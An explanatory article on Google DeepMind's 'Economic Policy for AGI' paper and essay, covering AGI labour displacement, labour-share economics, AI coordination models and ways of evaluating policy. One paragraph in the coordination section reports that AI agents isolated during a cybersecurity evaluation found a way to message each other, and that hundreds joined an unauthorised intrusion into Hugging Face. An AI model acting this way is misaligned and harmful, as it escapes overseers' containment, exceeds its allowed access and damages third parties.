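# Google DeepMind's paper "Economic Policy for AGI"

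## What Google DeepMind published

"Economic Policy for AGI" is a research paper about what governments could do if artificial intelligence takes over much of the work people are now paid to do. Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory of Google's parent company, Alphabet, listed it on its publications site in November 2026. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Shane Legg, DeepMind's co-founder and Chief AGI Scientist, told the Financial Times in September 2026 that it was too early to declare that AGI had arrived, according to Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*. But he and his colleagues expect it soon, and the paper is meant to help prepare for it.

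*Economic Policy for AGI* assesses twenty-four measures in labour, welfare and tax policy, using an automated method with several software agents. It recommends a "phased, 'least regret' strategy", which introduces measures in stages and selects ones that would not prove a terrible mistake in any future. The main measure is a negative income tax, which pays people whose income is below a set level and gradually withdraws the payment as they earn more. The strategy also includes targeted industrial policy, which is government support for selected industries or kinds of production.

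The paper is easy to confuse with an essay of the same title that DeepMind published two months earlier. The essay covers eleven policies.

### The problem behind the paper

The paper's premise is that AGI could cause a "profound, structural displacement of human labour". The important word is "structural", which comes from how economists classify unemployment by cause.

A cook whose restaurant closes, and who starts at another restaurant three weeks later, is frictionally unemployed in between. There was a job for her all along and it took some time to find it. Telephone switchboard operators had a different problem when exchanges became automatic: nobody anywhere was going to hire them for that work again, however long they searched. Theirs was structural unemployment, and the way out of it was to learn another trade, move, or retire. (There is also cyclical unemployment, which a recession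 causes and a recovery mostly cures.)

Switchboard operators could move into other work, but AGI might do that other work more cheaply too. DeepMind's definition of AGI covers cognitive abilities but not necessarily physical ones, so AGI could plan a plumber's job and order the parts without being able to crawl under the sink. Economists disagree about how far displacement would go and whether it would last. "Economic Policy for AGI" therefore assesses each policy across a range of outcomes, from "mild frictional shocks", where AI disrupts people's jobs and they find others, to a "post-labour asymptote". An asymptote is a line that a curve approaches but need not reach, and here it represents an economy that needs almost no human labour. The abstract calls this end of the range theoretical. Including it still changes the assessment considerably, because a service that helps people find vacancies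 is useful after mild shocks but nearly pointless near the asymptote.

The labour share, the part of national income that workers receive as wages and benefits, is the usual measure of how much of the economy's income reaches people through their work. The rest, the capital share, goes to the owners of machines, buildings, software and companies. Suppose a bakery has £100,000 a year left after paying for flour and electricity. If £60,000 goes to the staff and £40,000 to the owner, the landlord and the bank, the labour share is 60%. If new equipment then doubles the total to £200,000 and the wage bill rises to £80,000, the staff earn more but the labour share falls to 40%.

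A falling labour share need not mean that anyone has lost a job or taken a pay cut, but it can still widen inequality, since far fewer people live on capital than on wages. Trammell and Ho, in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, treat this as the milder of two dangers. In the worse one, many people lose their jobs to AGI, and those who had little in savings cannot support themselves. In the milder one, plenty of well-paid jobs survive, but the capital share rises steeply and inequality rises with it. In the paper's limiting case, the labour share would be near zero. Businesses would sell as much as ever with almost nobody on the payroll, and their customers would need a source of income other than a job.

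Two kinds of existing policy bear on this, and the paper calls for a fresh look at both.

Automatic stabilisers are taxes and benefits that support incomes in a downturn without any new political decision. Unemployment benefit is the familiar example, but income tax is one too. Suppose the tax rate is 20% on everything above £10,000. Someone who earns £30,000 pays £4,000 and keeps £26,000. If her employer cuts her hours and she earns £20,000, she pays £2,000 and keeps £18,000. Her pay before tax has fallen by £10,000, but her take-home pay has fallen by only £8,000. Across millions of households, this keeps spending in shops higher than it would otherwise be, which saves some other people's jobs.

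Governments designed these stabilisers for recessions, which end. The state borrows for a year or two, then people go back to work, benefit claims fall and tax receipts recover. If the jobs never come back, claims stay high, receipts stay low, and a temporary measure has to become permanent. Many unemployment schemes also stop paying after some months, on the assumption that a willing worker will have found a job by then.

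Redistribution is the wider term, covering any use of taxes, payments or public services that leaves some people with more than their market income and others with less, such as a child benefit funded from income tax. Much of it currently depends on employment, because workers build up entitlements to pensions and unemployment pay from their wages. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, expects that if AGI disrupts labour markets and governments leave the outcome to the market, the gains will go mainly to those who own capital and control the technology. He argues that compensating everyone else would require ways of distributing income that are "independent of work". His example is a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, whatever they earn. The negative income tax that DeepMind's paper prefers is also independent of work in its basic form,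 since a person with no job and no other income receives the full amount, but it pays less as a person's income rises.

The strategy's stated aim is to "secure consumer welfare and democratise the gains of technological progress". Economists use "consumer welfare" to mean how well off people are as buyers. The phrase is slightly odd in a paper about labour, where readers might expect the welfare of workers, but it fits a range of futures, including one in which people still buy things but hardly anyone has a job.

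### The essay with the same title

*Economic Policy for AGI* (2026) is an essay by Julian Jacobs, an economist and research scientist at Google DeepMind, and Alex Imas, its Director of AGI Economics. It evaluates eleven policies under four headings: agency and democratic empowerment, welfare and resilience, durability across scenarios, and feasibility and implementation. It presents the result as a roadmap for managing the transition.

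*Economic Policy for AGI* has a publication date of 9 July 2026 in its web page's metadata, but the DeepMind Institute site that carries it launched on 16 September 2026. Curi (2026), in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*, reported that day that economic policy for AGI was among the subjects of the institute's first publications. The July date most likely records when somebody first set up the page. The metadata of another launch essay, Cave (2026), in *Principles for a New Utopianism*, also gives a date before the launch, 4 September. The economics essay has a further edit on 17 September, the day after the launch.

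It is unclear how the essay and the paper are related. The essay may be a short public version of the paper, or the paper may have grown out of the essay. The titles match, both documents come from DeepMind, and the essay's discussion of "durability across scenarios" closely resembles the paper's range of disruptions. But the paper's abstract does not mention the essay, and it uses "we advocate" without giving names, so it does not show whether Jacobs and Imas also wrote the paper. It also does not list the twenty-four measures, so the essay's eleven may be a selection from them, or the two lists may only overlap. Until that is clear, it would be a mistake to attribute the paper's strategy to the essay, or to assume that a policy that did well in the essay also did well in the paper.

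The DeepMind Institute is a platform for essays and debate about AGI. Its directors are Legg, who is also the managing editor; Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chair; and James Manyika, Google's president of research, labs, technology and society. Researchers from outside the company can also publish there. In their launch essay, the three directors warn that contributors "will not always agree" and will probably change their minds as evidence comes in. According to a disclaimer on its website, the institute's pieces are conversation starters that reflect their authors' ideas and "should not be read as Google's official view".

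That disclaimer applies to the essay but, as worded, not to the paper, because it covers only the institute's own pieces and the paper is on Google DeepMind's research publications site. The paper is still not necessarily company policy. Laboratories routinely publish their employees' research without adopting the conclusions, and the paper's abstract doesn't commit Google to lobbying for a negative income tax or helping to pay for one. The distinction has some practical importance because Google sells AI and would be an obvious payer of any new tax on AI profits. The recommendation is best read as coming from researchers at a company with a large stake in the answer.

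### Economics at Google DeepMind

DeepMind is known for game-playing programs, protein structure prediction and the Gemini models, but its interest in economic policy is fairly new. In 2025 it advertised for a Senior AI Economist. Storyboard18's *Google DeepMind is hiring an economist* describes the job as leading a new area of research into "post-AGI economics", including how power and resources might be distributed, and building simulations to test possible futures.

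Some of the laboratory's researchers were already writing on the subject. Jacobs was one of seven co-authors of *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin, Leibo and colleagues, 2025), published that September, which considers what happens when AI agents trade with one another too fast for people to supervise. They call such a system a "sandbox economy" and classify it by whether it was designed or emerged unplanned, and by how easily its effects spread to the human economy. They think the world is drifting towards an unplanned system whose effects spread easily, with dangers that include systemic economic risk and worse inequality. The 2026 work also addresses inequality, but it is about supporting people, while the 2025 paper is mostly about designing markets for machines.

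Google DeepMind published a second advert in January 2026, for a Chief AGI Economist in London. Business Today's *Google DeepMind to study how economies function after AGI* (2026) quotes DeepMind as calling the economy "one of the most critical and least understood" of the fundamental questions in a post-AGI world.

By the institute's launch in September, Imas had the title Director of AGI Economics. The title in the January advert was different, so it is unclear whether he filled that post. In a note on 5 November 2026, he wrote that he had joined DeepMind to develop a research programme on the economics of AGI. He described another work, *The Economics of Intelligence*, published at the end of October, as the first in a series of projects from his group. The policy essay came out six weeks before that work, so he evidently does not count the essay as part of the series. Google also has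 an *AI & Economy Research Program*, whose outside advisers include Michael Spence, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Diane Coyle, a professor of public policy at Cambridge.

The new project matters for the policy question because it examines what the disruption would look like as it arrived. In *The Economics of Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) ask why the wider economy looks almost unchanged even though AI agents can do vastly more than before. Part of their explanation is that people have mistakenly focused on competence, their term for a single agent's ability to do tasks such as writing code or mathematics, which is what most benchmarks measure. Because firms are groups, coordination, or how well agents work together, may determine when the visible transformation comes.

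The argument draws on the economist Ronald Coase's idea that a firm stops growing when organising another activity internally costs more than buying it on the market. If agents become good enough at coordinating, that limit could stop holding, and the economy could end up with a very different set of firms from today's. Imas and his co-authors also define their thresholds, including one for "minimal AGI", by AI's effects on the economy, whereas the institute's launch essay defines AGI by comparison with the human brain. A system could meet the brain test for some time before it met an economic one.

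One of the two main conclusions of "Economic Policy for AGI" is that AI will probably affect wages before it affects employment. If that is right, unemployment benefit, the best-known stabiliser, is poorly suited to the early effects, because it starts when a job ends and does little for someone who keeps her job at two-thirds of the pay. A payment tied to income, such as a negative income tax, would respond to the pay cut, provided that the cut left her income below the level at which the payments stop.

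## Whether AGI would displace human labour for good

"Economic Policy for AGI" assumes that AI will become able to do most of the tasks that people do for a living, and do them more cheaply than people can. It also assumes that new tasks that need a person will not appear fast enough to make up for the lost ones, so employers' demand for human work will fall and never recover.

Machines have met the first two conditions many times without causing a lasting shortage of work. The economist David Ricardo worried about this two centuries ago, after first expecting machinery to benefit everybody. In a June 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Alex Imas said Ricardo was right that machines would take over the jobs of his day, but missed that the automated goods would become cheap and that people would spend the savings on services, which took workers to provide. By Imas's account,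 the employment rate among Americans of prime working age in 2026 was the highest on record apart from 2000. Anyone who expects permanent displacement therefore has to explain why new work would not appear this time, or why AI would do that work too.

### How far the disruption could go

The outcomes in the paper differ in how much of this chain holds. In a mild frictional shock, the third step fails because new tasks appear in time. At the post-labour asymptote, every step holds for both physical and office work.

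*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for some of the possibilities in between. It describes three possible American economies in 2030. The paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, and has no connection with DeepMind's twenty-four policies. The table combines its results with figures from Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

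| Scenario for 2030 | Share of tasks AI does | GDP compared with no AI | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | 1.6% higher | 0.1 percentage points higher |
| Substantial | 12% | 8.3% higher | 4.6% |
| Extreme | Nearly a third | 32% higher | Nearly 12% |

In the extreme scenario, the labour share falls from 60% to 45%. Nearly one in five workers in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs) is unemployed. Pay in those occupations is 11.5% lower than it would have been without AI, while pay in all other occupations is 34% higher, because workers there benefit from a much larger economy and AI does not compete with them.

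That disruption is severe but far from the asymptote. The model stops at 2030 and leaves out advances in robotics. In principle, a software engineer who loses her job can always become an electrician, and unemployment is high because retraining and job searches take time. Once everyone has moved, all workers in the model earn the same wage again, typically a higher one than before. The displacement from software engineering is therefore lasting, but human labour in general would be displaced for good only if AI could also do the electrician's job.

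Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. Anthropic acknowledges that it does not know how AI will affect the economy, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026). The researchers also surveyed 10,980 American adults, whose median answers imply something close to the substantial scenario, but these expectations are hardly evidence of what will happen.

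### What AI can do, and at what price

Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek write in their introduction to *The Economics of Transformative AI* that leading laboratories and researchers increasingly agree that AI may match or exceed people in virtually all cognitive domains within a decade. AI is already close to doing so on short, well-defined work. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) collect results from several tests in *Organizing Intelligence*, the technical paper that accompanies their essay *The Economics of Intelligence*. On one test covering 44 occupations, leading models equalled or beat experienced professionals on 48% to 71% of tasks. On another, covering banking, consulting, law and medicine, models scored 67% on tasks they could finish in one go and 24% on work with many steps. Several of these results date from 2025 and models have improved since, so the scores are better read as a minimum.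 The gap between the two kinds of task should remain informative for longer, since most jobs are closer to work with many steps.

Even when an AI system can do a task, a firm will still hire a person if the person is cheaper. Suppose a lawyer reviews two contracts an hour and an AI system reviews twenty. If the system costs £10 an hour to run, each review costs 50p. The lawyer could match that only by working for £1 an hour, so she would do something else. But suppose other firms want the same computer chips for more valuable work, and bid the cost of running the system up to £400 an hour. Each review now costs £20, and the lawyer can compete at anything up to £40 an hour, even though the AI is still ten times as fast as she is.

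Under the principle of comparative advantage, a person can be worse than AI at everything and still find work, provided that her wage reflects the difference and she is willing to accept it. Computing power is still scarce enough for this condition to hold. Patel pointed out that an H100, a widely used AI chip, cost more to rent in 2026 than three years earlier, even though better chips and far more of them had become available. Smarter models had made an hour of computing worth more. But if running an AI system eventually costs pennies, comparative advantage will only guarantee people jobs at wages they cannot live on.

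Economic theory predicts a better outcome for the average wage than many people expect. In the substantial scenario, AI does 12% of the economy's tasks and cuts the cost of each by about 36%. If the economy could add capital (machines, buildings and computers) without raising its cost per unit, the whole gain would go to workers, and the average wage would end up about 5.5% higher than without AI. Korinek and colleagues assume that the economy cannot add capital that fast. AI's demand for capital therefore raises the cost of renting it by about 4.6%, including for firms that mostly employ people, and the average wage ends up only 1.9% higher.

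If capital arrived even more slowly, wages could fall. The danger is greatest when AI takes over a lot of work but does it only slightly more cheaply than people, which the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call "so-so automation". The wages for that work then go to the owners of the machines, and there is little saving to share. Patel raised a similar possibility with Phil Trammell, Imas's fellow guest: AI might put many people out of work without creating enough wealth to compensate them. Trammell thought this possible but "a pretty narrow window", because technology that could automate so many jobs would probably also make the economy grow quickly. That is a good answer for the long run, since the cost of having AI do a given task tends to fall, but a few bad years before then would still matter a great deal to the people laid off.

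### How more capital changes the labour share

AI may also change how much capital each worker has. Whether workers' share of income then rises or falls depends on how easily firms can replace labour with capital. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of capital and firms respond by using 2% more capital per worker, σ is about 2, while if they use only 0.5% more, σ is about 0.5.

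In a constant-elasticity production function, a standard way to model how capital and labour combine, σ stays the same however much capital there is. Call the amount of capital K and the amount of labour L, and assume that each earns what one more unit of it would add to output. When capital per worker rises by some multiple, the ratio of capital income to labour income changes by that multiple raised to a power:

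(K/L)^((σ−1)/σ)

Take an economy where capital receives 40% of income and labour 60%, and quadruple the capital per worker.

- If σ is 2, the exponent is ½, and the square root of 4 is 2. The ratio of capital income to labour income doubles, from 40:60 to 80:60. Labour gets 60 parts out of 140, or about 43%.
- If σ is 0.5, the exponent is −1, which turns 4 into ¼. The ratio goes from 40:60 to 10:60, and labour gets 60 parts out of 70, or about 86%.
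- If σ is exactly 1, the exponent is zero and labour keeps its 60%.

The same large increase in machines can cut the labour share by more than a quarter or raise it by nearly half, depending on how easily machines can substitute for workers. When substitution is hard, the supply of workers limits how much the machines can produce, so owners have to pay more for labour.

Wages rise in all of these cases. With σ at 2, output per worker rises by 96% and the wage by 40%. With σ at 0.5, output per worker rises by only 43%, but the wage roughly doubles. More capital of the kind firms already have makes each worker more productive, even when it shrinks labour's share of income. Automation can push wages down only if capital gains new abilities, and the calculation above holds those abilities fixed.

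AGI could make capital a better substitute for labour. A hospital can't replace a nurse with a second building, but it might replace her with a capable enough robot. With perfect substitution, σ is infinite and the exponent is 1, so quadrupling capital per worker moves the ratio of capital income to labour income from 40:60 to 160:60 and reduces the labour share to 27%. Wages don't change, and all the growth goes to capital. This case comes closest to the post-labour asymptote, because the labour share approaches zero if capital keeps accumulating.

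Korinek and colleagues also use a σ, which they set at 0.5, but theirs measures how easily the economy can substitute one task for another. Within a single task, their model treats labour and capital as perfect substitutes. Their 0.5 is therefore not the reassuring case above, and the labour share falls in all three of their scenarios.

### New tasks and bottlenecks

New tasks for people can make up for automated ones, and the Anthropic Institute's model represents this as the ratio of new tasks to automated tasks. If AI takes over tasks worth 10% of the wage bill and people get new tasks worth 4%, the ratio is 0.4 and human work falls by a net 6%. At a ratio of 1, there is no net loss. The researchers choose the ratio for each scenario and hold it constant, so the model can show the effects of a slow supply of new tasks but cannot predict whether the supply will be slow.

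History suggests that new tasks do appear, but they don't necessarily suit the people who need them. American telephone operators gradually lost their jobs to automatic exchanges between about 1920 and 1940, although the technology existed at the start. According to Imas, most found other work, but it paid less and many were underemployed. He considers this kind of slow change one of the worst ways for AI to arrive, because politicians respond quickly to a sudden jump in unemployment but may hardly notice people gradually moving into worse jobs.

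The stronger reason to doubt the historical pattern is that a new task helps people only if AI cannot do it too. Past machines were narrow, and Trammell argues that no good has ever been produced without human work at some stage. A factory may have nobody on the assembly line, but people built its machines, mined the metal for them and wrote the software. Across the whole supply chain, capital receives only about 50% of the income from American computers and electronics, and that share has been very stable. Trammell and Imas both expect AI to change this, so that at least some goods need no human work at any stage. If they are right, Ricardo's mistake is a weaker precedent than it looks, because the economy he was wrong about had no such goods.

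Until then, the tasks that AI cannot do may become more valuable. When tasks depend on one another, making most of them cheap shifts spending towards those that are still expensive. Estimates by Ben Jones and his co-authors, summarised in EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026), give an idea of the size of this effect in scientific research. If AI did all the work that requires no physical activity, output in computer science and statistics could rise as much as fifteenfold. In chemistry and biology it would rise three- or fourfold, because people would still have to run the experiments, and good laboratory technicians would be in great demand.

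Verification may be another such bottleneck, as Christian Catalini and others have argued. Someone has to check what AI produces, and a person can check only so much in a day. The business professor Ethan Mollick encountered this problem on projects with the AI model Claude Fable 5.2, according to EconoTimes. AI critics and fact-checkers found errors and proposed fixes, but they did not assess whether the work as a whole was too long, repetitive or unappealing, so Mollick had to do that himself.

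I don't expect bottlenecks alone to keep most people in work. A task can be indispensable and highly paid while employing very few people, and it stops being a bottleneck once a machine can do it. AI can already do some of the checking. Legal responsibility may last longer, because a court can hold an auditor liable and the client may insist on a human signature even if the software makes fewer mistakes. That client would be paying for the person as much as for the audit.

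### Work that people want from people

Imas calls this kind of work the relational sector, meaning goods and services that buyers value more because a human took part. He thinks the usual examples, ballerinas and baristas, are the wrong ones. AI could take over most of a doctor's job, including the insurance forms and the phone calls to drug companies, while patients still paid extra for a person to deliver the diagnosis and support them through it. The doctor's job would then belong to the relational sector.

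Imas has some experimental evidence. In one study, he and his colleagues asked people how much real money they would pay for an art print, telling some that a person had made it and others that AI had. When only one copy existed, people valued the human print much more highly. When there were 500 copies, they offered much less for the human print and the same amount for the AI one. Imas thinks buyers of the single human print felt a connection with the artist, whereas they already saw the AI print as a commodity. The result supports his view that the preference for human-made work is real. It also suggests that the preference may be fragile, because much of it disappeared when people were told there were 499 other copies. And a result about art prints may not apply to services such as preparing tax returns.

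The labour share would roughly equal the share of spending that went on human work if machines made everything else. Trammell explained in the same interview why that share could stay high or fall. If machines can produce unlimited food, transport and entertainment, people may soon have as much of these as they want. Extra machine-made goods then become nearly worthless, spending moves to whatever humans provide, and the labour share stays high. But machines could also keep producing new kinds of goods that people want just as much. People would then keep spending on machine-made goods, and the labour share could approach zero even if many people still enjoyed live performances.

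He expects the second outcome, and asks people to imagine an economist in medieval Mongolia trying to predict the effects of automation. If she considered only the goods she knew, she might conclude that everyone would soon have enough yogurt, yurts and horses, and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people found many other things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending.

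The number of transistors in the world has grown at least a trillionfold, but Patel, citing work by the economist Chad Jones, noted that the share of the economy that pays for computing has been falling. Each additional calculation was worth less than the last. The rising rental price of AI chips might mean that this has stopped, because AI has given people so many new uses for computing power.

Trammell's prediction seems more likely to me in the very long run, because there is no obvious limit to the range of things machines can make, but there may be one to what people want specifically from other people. But nobody has measured the preferences that would settle the question. Imas wants surveys of how much people would pay for a service with and without a human in each part of it, and he has called for "a Manhattan Project for data". Until somebody collects that data, confident forecasts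 of either a zero labour share or plentiful human work rest mostly on intuition.

### Why coordination could set the timing

Imas, Koh and Legg illustrate their argument about coordination with a small economy of six coders, six writers and two coordinators. Each coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, each writer has the opposite scores, and a firm needs both skills. A coder alone has a combined score of only 1.8 because she writes badly. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 at each skill, for a combined score of 5. An AI that scored 3 at each would outperform any of these people working alone, but not the team.

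Coordination determines how large a firm can usefully get. A bigger firm can divide work more finely, but its people spend more time in meetings and more gets lost when they hand work over. In the example, the best size for a firm is 1.75/(1 − c) − 1, where c is the average coordination score of its members. The coders and writers score 0.75, so their best firm size is six. At 0.96 it is about 43, and it grows without limit as c approaches 1. Better coding or writing raises each worker's output but doesn't change the best size.

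Copies of one AI model might eventually coordinate much better than people, because they can share all their information without meetings and have no careers to protect. If their returns to scale crossed the threshold of 1, so that doubling the number of copies more than doubled output, a single enormous AI firm could serve a large market more cheaply than any number of smaller ones. They seem to be well short of that threshold. Imas and colleagues cite an estimate by the researcher Toby Ord which implies that doubling the number of agents on a task raises output by about 40% to 60%, though this leaves out the value of finishing sooner.

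Another of their examples is odd evidence for poor coordination. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a cybersecurity evaluation found a way to exchange messages, and 700 of them took part in an unauthorised intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The researchers treat this as a breakdown because the agents were not doing their assigned work, but hundreds of agents also acted together without anyone having organised them.

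The prediction that wages will move before employment comes from the same model. When AI reaches the average person's skill and coordination, all fourteen people keep their jobs. But firms can run as many copies of the AI as they like, which expands output and lowers its price. The coders and writers had been earning a premium for being scarce, and their wage falls from 4.15 to 2.90. The coordinators' wage falls from 2.41 to 1.30. If AI then becomes better than everyone at coding and writing, but no better at coordinating, the specialists earn 0.39. That is less than a tenth of their original pay, but they all keep working because the model assumes they would get only 0.25 by staying out of production.

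In another version, the researchers raise what people get outside these firms from 0.25 to 1, and AI affects jobs much more. If its skills improve gradually inside firms that employ both people and AI, those firms shed specialists steadily until none are left. If its coordination improves instead, the specialists keep their jobs until the score reaches about 0.85, when AI-only firms undercut the human ones and all twelve specialists lose their jobs at once. Their wage premium disappears at the same moment, so watching wages would give little advance warning.

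The model also assumes that pay can fall freely, but real employers are often reluctant to cut it. Korinek and colleagues note that the slower firms are to cut wages, the more the damage takes the form of lost jobs. The expectation that wages will fall first is therefore reasonable for freelancers, whose prices change with every contract, but much weaker for salaried staff.

### What American data show in late 2026

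Labour's share of US gross domestic income, measured as employee pay and benefits, was 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026, as International Business Times (December 2026) reported in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* If the rest of the year is similar, 2026 will be the first year since records began in 1929 in which the share is below half.

The 49.6% and the 60% in the economic models measure different things, so the gap between them does not mean that the labour share has fallen by ten points. The 49.6% counts only what employers pay their employees, so it leaves out what a self-employed plumber earns. It is also a share of a total that includes depreciation (the value that buildings and equipment lose each year) and some taxes on production. Measures nearer 60% usually count part of self-employed people's income as labour income, and many use a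 narrower total. For the same reason, the 49.6% does not mean that the labour share is close to the 45% of the extreme scenario, which starts from 60%.

The labour share can be hard to interpret even when it is measured consistently. Imas noted that some economists see a decline over the past 20 or 30 years, mostly before modern AI, while at least one study finds no fall after holding the accounting rules constant. A fall is compatible with displacement, but the AI boom could also lower the 49.6% figure without displacing anyone. Companies have bought vast numbers of chips that quickly wear out or become obsolete, and their depreciation counts towards gross income but goes to no worker. Large profits at chipmakers have a similar effect.

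There is little sign of displacement in national employment or productivity figures. The employment rate is high, as Imas pointed out. If AI were replacing many workers while output held up, output per hour should also be rising fast. It rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter, a rate at the low end of its range over the previous two years, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (November 2026), in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...*. The economist Jason Furman, in EconoTimes' summary, sees early evidence of a small productivity gain from AI but considers even that debatable. He is more confident that spending on data centres and rising share prices have supported demand.

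Imas and colleagues summarise several studies that found junior employment fell by 7.7% to 19% in the occupations most exposed to AI, mainly because firms hired fewer people. Starting wages fell by 4.2%. Senior workers' jobs and pay held steady or rose. On freelance platforms, the number of jobs and earnings fell after generative AI arrived, and the remaining jobs were more complex. However, chatbots have had very little effect on overall earnings or hours, and only 3% to 7% of the time saved translated into higher pay for workers. That last result predates the spread of AI agents, which can carry out whole tasks by themselves.

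Imas and colleagues see these findings as consistent with their model, in which AI can match junior workers most easily and senior workers keep an advantage in coordination. The findings fit the model well on the difference between junior and senior staff, but they fit "wages first" less well, because the reported falls in junior employment are larger than the fall in starting pay. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different studies, but the pattern is what one would expect if firms find it easier to stop hiring than to offer new recruits less.

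Other events may also have affected junior workers. Technology companies hired heavily in 2021 and cut back as interest rates rose in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. Comparing occupations more and less exposed to AI doesn't fully separate these effects from AI's, because software is both highly exposed and unusually sensitive to interest rates. The freelance evidence is more persuasive, since demand shifted soon after the new tools appeared and in the kinds of work they could do. But freelancers on online platforms are a small part of the labour force, and few of them have an employer who might retrain them or move them to another team.

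Korinek and colleagues point out that national figures that show little change could mean either that AI's effects will stay small or that a much larger change has only just begun. Their scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027, so the data from 2026 could look much the same in either case. That is a good reason to want policies that work in several scenarios, as Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner recommend, but it also makes such policies harder to test.

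## How the policies were evaluated

No government has tried a negative income tax in an economy with AGI, so there are no past results to judge it by. "Economic Policy for AGI" instead relies on what its abstract calls an "automated, multi-agent evaluation methodology", which the abstract doesn't explain further. "Automated" suggests that software did most of the assessing, and "multi-agent" suggests that several AI agents or simulated people took part, but their role is unclear.

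They may have been judges, each a language model that reads a description of a policy, considers how it would work under some level of disruption, and gives it a score. Or they may have been the inhabitants of a simulated economy, such as workers and firms, and the researchers could have observed how they behaved under each policy. Judges seem more likely, because it would be very hard to build a single simulation that could handle twenty-four different labour, welfare and tax measures. But DeepMind has advertised for an economist whose work would include building simulations, and a system could combine judges with a simulation.

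To predict whether a negative income tax would make people work less, an AI judge would form an opinion from what economists have written about such schemes. A simulation would give each worker a wage and some dislike of long hours, introduce the payments, and count the hours worked. The judge could repeat a common mistake in the literature, while the simulation could be wrong because a programmer misjudged how much people dislike long hours. The judge could also consider whether a parliament would pass the scheme, which few economic simulations attempt.

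### Testing taxes on simulated workers

The best-known attempt to design policy in a simulated economy is *The AI Economist* (2020), by Stephan Zheng and colleagues at the software company Salesforce. Its main setting is a small two-dimensional world where a few workers of differing skill gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for money. The workers learn how to respond to taxes through reinforcement learning, rather than following rules written by the researchers. In reinforcement learning, software tries out actions and gradually does more of whatever earns it a reward. A worker's reward rises with its income and falls with its effort, so it can learn to work less if taxes are high enough.

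A tax-setting planner learns at the same time. The simulation runs for ten tax periods of 100 days, and the planner sets the tax rates at the start of each one. *Large Legislative Models* (2024), a later work by other researchers, reports that the planner chooses from a fixed list of rates for each income bracket or leaves the rate alone, and that its reward is the change in social welfare from one step to the next. Over millions of steps, the workers adapt to the taxes and the planner adapts to the workers.

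Social welfare is measured as productivity multiplied by equality. Productivity is the workers' total income. Equality is one minus the Gini index, a measure of inequality that is zero when everyone has the same income and close to one when a single person has nearly all of it. Suppose one tax schedule gives a total income of 1,000 coins and an equality of 0.5, and another gives 900 coins and 0.65. They score 500 and 585, so the planner would choose the second despite its lower income. Somebody who cared mainly about output would choose the first. The researchers made a value judgement about how to weigh equality against output when they wrote the formula, before the simulation began.

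"Economic Policy for AGI" compares the planner's taxes with three alternatives: no tax, a copy of the US federal income tax, and a schedule from the economist Emmanuel Saez's theory, which derives tax rates from how strongly people's earnings respond to them. The planner's schedule produced the most equal incomes and scored 16% higher than the Saez schedule on the combined measure. Its top rate was higher than those of the US and Saez schedules.

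The workers also learned to avoid tax by earning different amounts in different tax periods, which lowers their total tax when rates fall as income rises. With a rate of 30% on the first 100 coins and 10% on the rest, a builder who earns 100 coins in each of two periods pays 60 in tax. If it saves up its wood and stone and earns 200 in one period and nothing in the other, it pays 40. Nobody programmed the workers to do this, and a simulation with fixed rules of behaviour might not have shown it.

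Zheng and colleagues also had people recruited online play a simplified version of the game. With these players, the AI's taxes balanced equality and productivity about as well as the Saez schedule, losing most of the advantage they had shown with software players. This may be because people behaved differently from the software, which had practised for millions of steps.

The simulation's main limitation for AGI policy is that it has no machines that can do a worker's job. Workers choose how much to work, and there is always a house to build. The simulation therefore tests whether taxes discourage people from working, whereas the danger in DeepMind's paper is that employers will no longer want their work. The simulation also has no firms, unemployment benefit or voters.

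Later simulations look more like a real economy. *ADAGE* (2025) includes an experiment with TaxAI, a simulator that builds on a standard model in which households save because they cannot fully insure themselves against bad years. A simulated government learned tax rates on income and assets that raised households' welfare compared with a free market. Households worked less while earning at higher average rates, and were no less equal. But a free market is easier to improve on than an existing tax system.

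Some models of an AI economy contain no agents of this kind. RAND, an American research organisation, simulated the years 2025 to 2045 by running equations for long-run growth many times with different random values. On average, an economy that embraced AI agents grew 3.8 percentage points a year faster than one that limited AI to tools. A finance ministry could use that figure to estimate future tax receipts, but not to choose between retraining and cash payments.

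Language models can now help to build simulations too. *AgentEconomist* (2026) describes a system that turns an economist's rough idea into an experiment a computer can run. One task in its user study is to investigate how a universal basic income would affect work and spending. Participants first attempt a task with a general-purpose model and then repeat it with AgentEconomist, so practice may explain part of any improvement. The study can also show only whether researchers find the system useful. It can't check whether the simulations are correct, because nobody knows the true effect of a permanent national basic income.

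### How far to trust AI judges

A panel of AI judges can assess far more policies and scenarios than a simulation can. If an evaluation used five levels of disruption and four criteria, each judge would have to give 480 scores to cover 24 policies. An economist who spent ten minutes on each score would need 80 hours, and would probably be less careful by the end. A language model could finish quickly, then repeat the scoring with slightly different instructions.

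Someone has to describe each policy before the scoring starts. A judge given only the name "negative income tax" could score a version that guarantees £4,000 a year or a very different one that guarantees £14,000. The researchers also have to choose which models act as judges and whether to give them different roles, such as labour economist and treasury official. The judges may score alone, or debate and then revise their scores. Debate can expose a mistake, but a confident judge can also persuade the others to abandon a correct answer, so it helps to keep the scores from before and after the debate.

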